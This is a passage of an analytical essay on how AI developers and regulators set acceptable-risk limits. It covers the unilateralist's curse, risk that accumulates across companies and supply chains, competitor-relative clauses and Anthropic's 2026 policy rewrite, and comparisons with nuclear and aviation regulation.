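Shared software can also turn a local harm into a wider one. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, since firms should agree that some people are poorly qualified. But each firm could meet its own limit on wrongful rejections even if every firm rejected the same people.

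Insurers call losses that build up in this way "accumulation risk". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes failures at a single point that many businesses depend on, losses from a shared outside event, and losses that arise when AI agents interact. For example, if a developer withdraws a popular model, many businesses' risks could change on the same day, even though none has changed its limit.

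### The unilateralist's curse

When any one company can release a dangerous model, the most optimistic company effectively decides whether one is released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one of them, a landowner named Thomas Austin who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", did so, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

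In the paper's model, everyone wants to act only if the result would be good for all. Each actor estimates the value of acting, with a random error that is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If acting would in fact do harm, and each of N actors has an independent probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For six developers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release acceptable, that chance is about 47%, even though none of them is reckless or selfish.

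The curse is worst when nobody can undo the action. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once users have downloaded the weights, the developer can neither take back access nor monitor what users do with the model. Everyone else then has to bear the risk that one company accepted.

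Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. This may correct some errors, but people often still disagree after a full discussion, and in some cases the evidence is dangerous to share.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. A developer would estimate the release's value assuming that every other company had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should proceed only if its estimate is larger than a typical error. The paper concedes that few people could do this calculation in practice, partly because real benefits and harms seldom reduce to one number.

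The remaining remedy is to let actors keep their own opinions but decide as a group. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference the next year could agree on guidelines. Under a majority vote, the group would make a mistake only if at least four of the six developers made it, which would happen about 0.13% of the time if their errors were independent. Requiring all six to agree would reverse the problem, because any one of them could then block a good release. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, they would block it 47% of the time.

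Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people who would bear the consequences. It also leaves out anyone who thought the project unwise and so never developed the ability to carry it out. Such a vote among AI companies would exclude one that had decided not to build frontier models because it thought they were too dangerous.

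Real AI companies differ from the actors in the model. A reader's comment on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the argument assumes everyone is acting for the common good. If companies have other motives, the model no longer proves that they will act too often. But a developer that gets a larger share of the benefits than of the harm has a reason to lean towards release. If that raised each company's chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one bad release would rise from 47% to 74%.

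Companies' errors may also be connected. If all six relied on the same faulty test, the chance of a bad release would be 10% instead of 47%, but a vote would not reduce that 10%, because all six would vote the same way.

The forum post's main objection is that people who acted against the prevailing view have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of it.

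Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. Regulation has grown since then, but frontier developers still do not need the EU's approval to release a model. Once a model's weights are published, no later stage can reliably catch a mistake. So the curse seems a good reason for caution about the most dangerous releases, but not about low-risk ones.

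### A risk that nobody owns

Limits can also fail to fit together when several organisations handle the same model in turn. Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, a software company uses it to draft instructions for patients leaving hospital, and nurses check the drafts. In the developer's tests, the model gives a wrong dose in 0.2% of answers, below its limit of 0.5%. A hospital that produces 50,000 drafts a year would therefore start with about 100 wrong doses. The software company's automatic check catches half of them. The nurses, who have learned that the drafts are almost always right, catch 30 of the remaining 50. Twenty patients go home with the wrong dose, and two of them complain. (All the figures are invented.)

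Each organisation is satisfied with the results on its own measure. The developer counts errors in test answers, the software company counts complaints from hospitals, and the hospital allows five reported errors a year. If 200 hospitals use the software, about 4,000 patients a year receive a wrong dose. None of the three organisations has estimated that total, so none has decided to accept it.

NIST recognises part of this problem. It warns that a developer's way of measuring risk may not match the deployer's, and that the developer may not disclose its method. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility, but that does not settle who must act on the 4,000. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list what a system depends on, or to assign responsibility where one organisation's work meets another's.

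The organisation at the end of the chain often cannot find the risk, however carefully it looks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' products interact, and appear only when somebody uses them together. In the hospital example, the nurses' trust in the drafts is part of the cause, and the developer could not have measured that trust in a laboratory.

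After an accident, each organisation can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes this as a "nobody's fault" environment, where poor records make it hard to find where the failure occurred or which organisation can fix it. Wang's method gives the deployer the final say except over the most dangerous model abilities, so it would at least identify who had accepted the risk. But the hospital can judge the risk properly only if its suppliers tell it what they measured and what they left out.

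### Why the reports are hard to compare

The formula for combined risk requires every developer's risk to be in the same unit, but developers' reports do not provide this. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose there would be 10 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, 14 with the models already available, and 15 once a new model comes out. One developer could correctly report that the new model leads to one extra attack, while another could correctly report that AI, including the new model, leads to five.

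The period matters too. A monthly risk of 0.1% is larger than a yearly risk of 1%, because it adds up to about 1.2% over a year. Koessler and colleagues add that percentage increases can mislead, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Companies may also respond differently when a threshold is crossed. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one may decide not to release the model, while another adds safeguards.

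Ziosi and colleagues note that developers mostly decide whether to accept each kind of risk separately, and often don't say how they would judge the combined risk. A company with six independent risks of 0.5% each has a total risk of about 3%.

A common criterion would make reports comparable, but it has to measure the right thing. All companies registered with America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with these companies' filings. For 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks on a company's own systems, the filings disclosed the type of risk involved, either before or after the incident. For harms to society, such as damage to news media or democratic processes, the figure was only 2%.

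### What variety is good for

Different limits do have advantages. They can fit local circumstances, such as Milton's shortage of nurses. If Ashford and Milton both published their results, other hospitals could also compare them to find out whether frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the alert, which would be harder if every hospital used the same setting. An error in one hospital's limit would also affect fewer patients than an error in a national limit.

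Variety can protect against shared mistakes in the systems themselves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off once they all adopt it. Several less accurate evaluators can do better overall if they make different mistakes. But this is an argument for using different models and tests, which organisations could do under a common limit on harm.

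A strict adopter may also set an example. In 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model for safety reasons, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests the decision could become a precedent for testing such models before release. But a precedent reduces a shared risk only if the least strict developers follow it.

Evidence on whether adopters follow is limited, though public comparison seems to help. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI companies reduced the differences between groups in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public. In both cases outsiders could see a measured result. Disclosing a general risk may help less. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies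 began to mention the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it, and their warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

In other industries, regulators that set limits separately sometimes arrive at the same one. Koessler and colleagues report that many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, and appear to have copied one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Some of that difference arises because they regulate different activities, from transporting dangerous substances to running fixed installations. But even public bodies with no product to sell have not agreed on a common limit for disasters of that size.

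## Limits that depend on what competitors do

A developer can set a fixed limit on risk, such as 1% a year, or a limit that rises when its competitors accept more risk.

An absolute limit caps total risk. A company might refuse to release a model if that would push the world's total above 150 serious cyberattacks a year. A relative limit caps only the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to the baseline of what would have happened without it. The same company might release the model if it would raise the number of attacks by no more than 10% above the baseline.

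Marginal risk is often the right thing to look at. A model that only repeats what is in a chemistry textbook adds nothing to the danger of chemical weapons, however great that danger is. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate total risk reliably, but people can still compare two models. A relative limit can also be strict. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

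Whether a risk limit shifts over time depends on its baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biological weapons is fixed at the tools available in 2021. If a company instead uses its competitors' latest models, the baseline changes with every release.

### How a moving baseline hides an increase

Suppose there are 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and ten new models come out one after another. Each raises the number of attacks by 10%. (The figures are invented.)

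| Release | Attacks per year | Increase over the model before | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

Every release passes a test that allows a 10% increase over the one before, yet after ten releases there are about 2.6 times as many attacks as at the start. The increases also grow, from 10 attacks a year for the first release to about 24 for the tenth, although both count as 10%. An absolute limit of 150 attacks a year would have stopped the fifth release, and so would a relative limit of 50% over a baseline fixed at 100.

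If ten companies each release one of the ten models, each can truthfully report that it made only a small difference. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and they note that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has warned of "risk creep". They think the dynamic is especially likely where no regulator or other body monitors the total.

### Clauses in six companies' policies

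By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The six clauses vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI expressly allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards in response to a competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust its security levels for a model whose abilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's comparison is with "publicly available research or existing tools", which might not include competitors' models, so the count of six depends partly on how one reads the vaguer clauses.

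A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally capable models, and either was enough for an attack, neither would meet the threshold, because the attack could have happened with the other. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

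Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. But they read the EU's Code of Practice for AI as allowing a company to consider comparable open models when it decides how well to protect its own model against theft. That makes sense, since there is little point in guarding a model if people can download an equivalent for free. It is unclear whether the Code allows similar comparisons for other safeguards.

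### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under this section, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, assess that its adjustment would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

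The public acknowledgement is valuable because it gives governments and customers a chance to object. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer achieves less. If a competitor's safeguards stopped 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from stopping 99% to stopping 60% and still keep the promise. The limit therefore depends mostly on how OpenAI itself interprets the word "meaningfully".

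It would also be difficult to establish what a competitor's model can do and how well it is protected. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A competitor may exaggerate its model's abilities, or keep its safeguards secret, making them look weaker than they are. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe that a competitor's model is more capable and less protected than it is.

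Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards can add more risk than they seem to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 criminals want a model's help, and all of them know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. Half of them will get through the competitor's safeguards whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI adds no risk by relaxing its own. But suppose that 40 of the criminals only ever use OpenAI's model, perhaps because it is better known. If OpenAI's safeguards are 99% effective, about 30 criminals get help, nearly all from the competitor, but if they are 60% effective, 46 get help. Criminals may also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither makes possible alone.

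The argument for matching a competitor is even weaker for accidents and loss of control. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more harm as more people use it, even if another company's chatbot gives the same advice. Each model that developers could lose control of also adds to the total risk.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 came close to an absolute limit. In a later version, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy matched levels of model ability to sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place. Anthropic gave no figure for "acceptable", but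 in normal circumstances the limit did not depend on what anyone else did.

Anthropic's policy always had an exception. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments.

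In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception, which had been written for an emergency, so that ordinary competition could trigger it. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a small amount of risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

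### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for GovAI, Williams and Freund identify the loss of the commitment to pause as a central change. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons as its own commitment. But the old policy would have required, at a later stage, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, and the new policy makes this a recommendation for the industry.

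Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result if every company knew exactly what safeguards the others had. In practice companies know little about one another, and the starting point matters most when they are unsure. If Anthropic didn't know what its competitors were doing, it would have kept its strong safeguards under the old policy, but the new one doesn't require it to adopt them.

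An appendix lists Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can also make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs no more to implement, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

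"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's very high threshold for automated research. The larger gap is that neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also when the public would most want somebody to hold back. In such a race, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe.

Anthropic added a procedure for relying on marginal risk. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high, and justifies going ahead partly because it adds only a small share of that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval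 from only two executives. This gives a veto to people with less day-to-day responsibility for the business. But the policy leaves judgement calls about its meaning, including whether the role was major, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of those two executives.

Anthropic's August report covers both absolute and marginal risk, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Reporting marginal risk would not by itself require the board's approval, because a company can report that comparison without relying on it.

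Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July but did not restore the promise to pause. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. It first claims that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that society should care about the total risk. This is hard to dispute, since careful developers can do little to reduce the total if most of it comes from a careless one.

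Anthropic predicts that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would "set the pace". Many people in the industry share this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a letter stating that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, as saying that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Companies that try to coordinate may also have to worry about antitrust law.

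The most contestable premise is that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Amodei believes that Anthropic improves the whole industry through a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they preferred Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and he also weakens the premise by conceding that the effect still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

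Anthropic concludes that pausing alone could make the world less safe, so it should not promise to do so. Whether that follows depends on amounts. Suppose Anthropic's models have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and its competitors' models have 2%. By pausing, Anthropic would cut the total from about 2.5% to 2%. The world would be less safe only if the loss of Anthropic's influence raised the competitors' risk by more than a quarter. If Anthropic's own risk were 0.1%, an increase of a twentieth would be enough. (The figures are invented, and Anthropic's policy does not estimate the real ones.)

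The argument is therefore strongest for a company whose own models are very safe. But such a company would seldom have had to pause under the old policy, which required Anthropic to pause only when it could not make its own models safe enough. In those cases, Anthropic's models would pose more risk, so it would need a larger benefit from staying in the race to justify going ahead.

Any developer can also use the same reasoning. If five companies each believe they are more responsible than the rest, all five can conclude that the world needs them to continue. Some of them must be wrong, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is continuing for the world's benefit or its own.

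Williams and Freund also report another reason for Anthropic's change. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Some evidence suggests that the thresholds were becoming difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the next threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and the duty to make a formal case for safety once it was crossed.

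### Critics and defenders

Some critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. The exception had been in the policy all along, but Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed this. Readers who had trusted that commitment now have less reason to trust its new commitments.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Amodei's own theory makes this more plausible, because a company influential enough to spread good practices can probably spread bad ones too.

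A third complaint is that Anthropic did not act on its own argument. If only regulation can solve a collective action problem, a company that cites one should push hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts fell short. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from the company. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

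On 30 November, Amodei called for legislation that would include a limit on using AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. As in its policy, the company is asking more of the industry than it promises to do alone.

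Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not make a model safe enough while others raced ahead. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They thought the second option would tempt Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third because they considered an honest policy better than a commitment the company would not keep.

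They also valued what Anthropic added. Its Risk Reports cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and reports whether it has met them, though it mostly judges its own progress.

The defence from honesty is partly convincing, but Anthropic could have been honest and still committed to more. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors. Publishing more also does not replace a pause, which Williams and Freund note would have been a credible signal of serious risk and might have prompted governments to act. They do not expect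 the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high while justifying release.

### What one company's reversal can show

The case shows that a company can change the kind of limit it has, not just its level. A company that stops at an absolute limit falls furthest behind when its competitors are careless, so that is when it will find a relative limit most attractive. If several companies have relative limits, one careless competitor can lead all the others to lower their safeguards without any of them changing its written policy.

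The exceptions in a policy deserve as much attention as its promises. Close readers of the 2024 exception could have seen that Anthropic's limit already depended partly on what its competitors did.

One reversal does not show that every self-chosen limit will give way, and Google DeepMind moved slightly in the other direction. In September 2025 it removed from its policy a line suggesting that its adoption of certain safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. It kept its view that the safeguards would do little good unless the whole field applied them.

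The case also does not show Anthropic's motives, because a company protecting its revenue could have written the same policy as one that sincerely believed the argument from collective action. Investors do not always punish caution. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay to its next model. But that delay was only a few weeks, and investors might have reacted differently to an indefinite one.

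Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because it dropped the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model. Nolan describes a delay of at least six weeks in training, while Eadicicco describes a pause in the general release of advanced models. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

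## How a common limit could be set, and by whom

If every frontier developer had to meet the same limit, a careless competitor would no longer give the others a reason to loosen their own limits. Someone would have to choose the limit, and someone would need the power to stop a company that exceeded it. Public bodies have done both for other dangerous technologies, and Britain's nuclear regulator has published a detailed account of its method.

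### Two numbers and a duty between them

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the licensing of British nuclear sites from HSE, judges their safety against nine numerical targets. It lists them in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a guide for inspectors last revised in 2020. Each target has an upper and a lower level, which follow HSE's two boundaries. Three of the targets concern deaths from accidents. One of these covers people on the site, and the table shows the other two.

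| Harm from accidents at a site | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the person off the site who is most at risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

Koessler and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues present the figures for an individual's risk of death as applying to each plant, but ONR applies them to the total risk from all the facilities on a site. If five reactors each gave a neighbour a one-in-20,000 chance of death a year, each would meet the limit on its own, but together they would exceed it. Operators therefore often give each facility a quota of the total risk.

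Nobody divides a total risk limit among AI developers in this way. Even ONR does so only within a site. Ten sites could each have a yearly chance of just under one in 100,000 of killing 100 people, which would give the country a chance of nearly one in 10,000. A limit on each AI company would likewise leave the combined risk without a limit unless the regulator also capped the total.

Between the two levels, the operator must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), inspectors ask what more the operator could do, and they expect it to be done unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

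No court has fixed the ratio of cost to benefit at which the cost of a safety measure becomes grossly disproportionate. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested a ratio of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. On those figures, if a filter would cost £5 million and prevent harm worth £1 million, a low-risk plant could do without it, but a higher-risk plant would have to install it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats the judgement as mainly qualitative and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument.

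ONR also ignores whether the operator can afford the filter, and holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources. But NIST lists resources among the reasons organisations' tolerances differ. Milton, the invented hospital that accepts more missed sepsis cases because it has fewer nurses, could not use its staffing as a justification with ONR.

The duty to reduce risk applies at every level of risk. An operator below the lower level must still make any reasonably practicable improvement, although ONR will not normally press for one. An operator that has done everything reasonably practicable may still be above the upper level, and ONR then expects it to stop unless there is no safer alternative. Article 9 of the EU AI Act has no upper level, so a provider that has done everything feasible can still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

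Apart from some limits on radiation doses, ONR's numbers have no legal force. Inspectors use them to decide what to examine closely and when to consider enforcement. ONR warns inspectors not to argue over small refinements to a calculation, because moving an estimate just under a target "does not make an unsafe situation safe". ONR's power comes from the operator's legal duty and its need for a licence.

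### Aircraft, medical devices and rockets

The American aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail, not to crashes overall. The European certification guidance AMC 25.1309 explains the arithmetic. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight-hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the one-in-ten-million allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

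The aviation safety limit came from accident records, a decision that new aircraft should be at least as safe as old ones, and a convenient guess about how many things can go wrong. It has worked well despite the guess, partly because manufacturers must show a regulator how they meet it before an aircraft can carry passengers.

A public authority can control risk without setting a numerical limit, as the regulation of medical devices shows. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but, like ISO/IEC 42001, does not say how strict the criteria must be. However, the FDA reviews the evidence for the riskiest devices before they go on sale, and it can refuse a device whose risks are too great for its benefits, even if the device meets the manufacturer's own criteria.

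Britain treats rocket launches similarly. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, an applicant for a launch licence must show that it has taken all reasonable steps to reduce risk. The regulator must then decide for itself whether the remaining risk to people not on board is acceptable. This approach could suit frontier AI better than a numerical limit that nobody can yet measure against, as long as the regulator is competent and gives its reasons, so that later applicants know what to expect.

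### What AI has and what it lacks

Failure data made the nuclear and aviation numbers usable. Engineers cannot observe a reactor for ten million years, so they estimate how often its parts and safety systems fail and combine the results. They cannot do this for a frontier model, which has no equivalent set of parts with known failure rates.

Nuclear safety targets are also limited to accidents, and ONR has separate principles for attacks. Many of the feared harms from AI are attacks. An analyst has to estimate how many people will attempt one, and attackers, unlike equipment faults, change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

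Licensing for AI is also missing, for political rather than technical reasons, since a legislature could introduce it at any time. In Britain, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. The operator has to make its case first, and any doubt counts against the operator. In the EU, a frontier developer can release a model without approval, and the AI Office then has to find grounds to intervene.

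Frontier AI has few operators. Those who drafted the EU's Code of Practice expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under its systemic-risk duties, so a regulator could know each of them well. It could not know all the many thousands of organisations that merely use AI, or everyone who downloads a model's published weights, that well.

These obstacles are much smaller for systems whose errors people can count. A health regulator, with its long experience judging medical evidence, could already cap the share of sepsis cases that an alert system may miss.

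### Choosing the level

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mostly set their risk limits in one of three ways. Some look at the risks people already run in daily life, an approach with the weaknesses that Otway and Cohen found in Starr's work. Many copy the limits of another industry or country. Only a few have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

Shipping regulators worked out how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. The method would work badly for AI because revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and counting deaths would leave out most of what people lose from disinformation or discrimination.

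Whoever sets the level must also decide whether one large disaster is worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total. The Dutch nuclear threshold is one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths, one in ten million for 100, and one in a billion for 1,000. For each tenfold rise in deaths, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the expected number of deaths also falls. For a disaster that could kill millions, a rule this steep would require a probability too low for anyone to demonstrate. Under a gentler rule, the permitted probability could fall more slowly than deaths rise, which would allow more expected deaths from the worst disasters than from moderate ones.

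### From a probability of harm to a test score

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use a limit on harm before anyone can estimate AI risk well. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much. Analysts would then map the steps by which a model could lead to that harm, and work back to the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would test its models against it, as companies already do.

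To see how this would work, suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 100 or more people. It divides this equally among ten developers, so each may add one in 10,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will try to use one developer's model for such an attack. The safeguards stop 95% of them, so one group a year gets help. If a group breaks into its target, there is a 2% chance that at least 100 people die. The model is therefore allowed to raise the group's chance of breaking in by up to 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5% of 2% is one in 10,000.

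The developer cannot test for that directly. It could ask security experts to attempt simulated attacks with and without several models, then compare each model's score on a standard test with how much it helped the experts. Suppose a model that completes 30% of the test tasks adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The capability threshold is then 30%, and the developer might act when a model reaches 20% to leave a margin for error.

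Every step is uncertain, and the errors multiply.

| Estimate | Optimistic | Central | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Share that gets past the safeguards | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that a successful attack kills 100 or more | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Permitted rise in a group's chance of success | 10 points | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |

The permitted rise is about 450 times larger in the optimistic column than in the cautious one, although the public limit is the same in both. Almost any model useful to programmers might fail under the cautious figures, while a model could make attacks far easier and still pass under the optimistic ones. The table leaves out the further uncertainty about how simulated attacks relate to real ones.

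The calculation is still worth doing, because it separates questions that different people can answer. Intelligence agencies may know how many groups would try, while the developer knows most about its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step, so that no single person can steer the total towards a convenient answer. The calculation also shows the effect of better safeguards. If they stopped 99% of groups instead of 95%, the permitted rise would be 2.5 points, and the developer could release a more capable model within the same limit.

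Because the estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues want limits on harm to inform decisions but not settle them. If a model appeared to exceed the limit, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. They expect companies to set limits first, but consider regulators the most legitimate source, since regulators have better incentives when other people bear the harm.

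### Which harms to include

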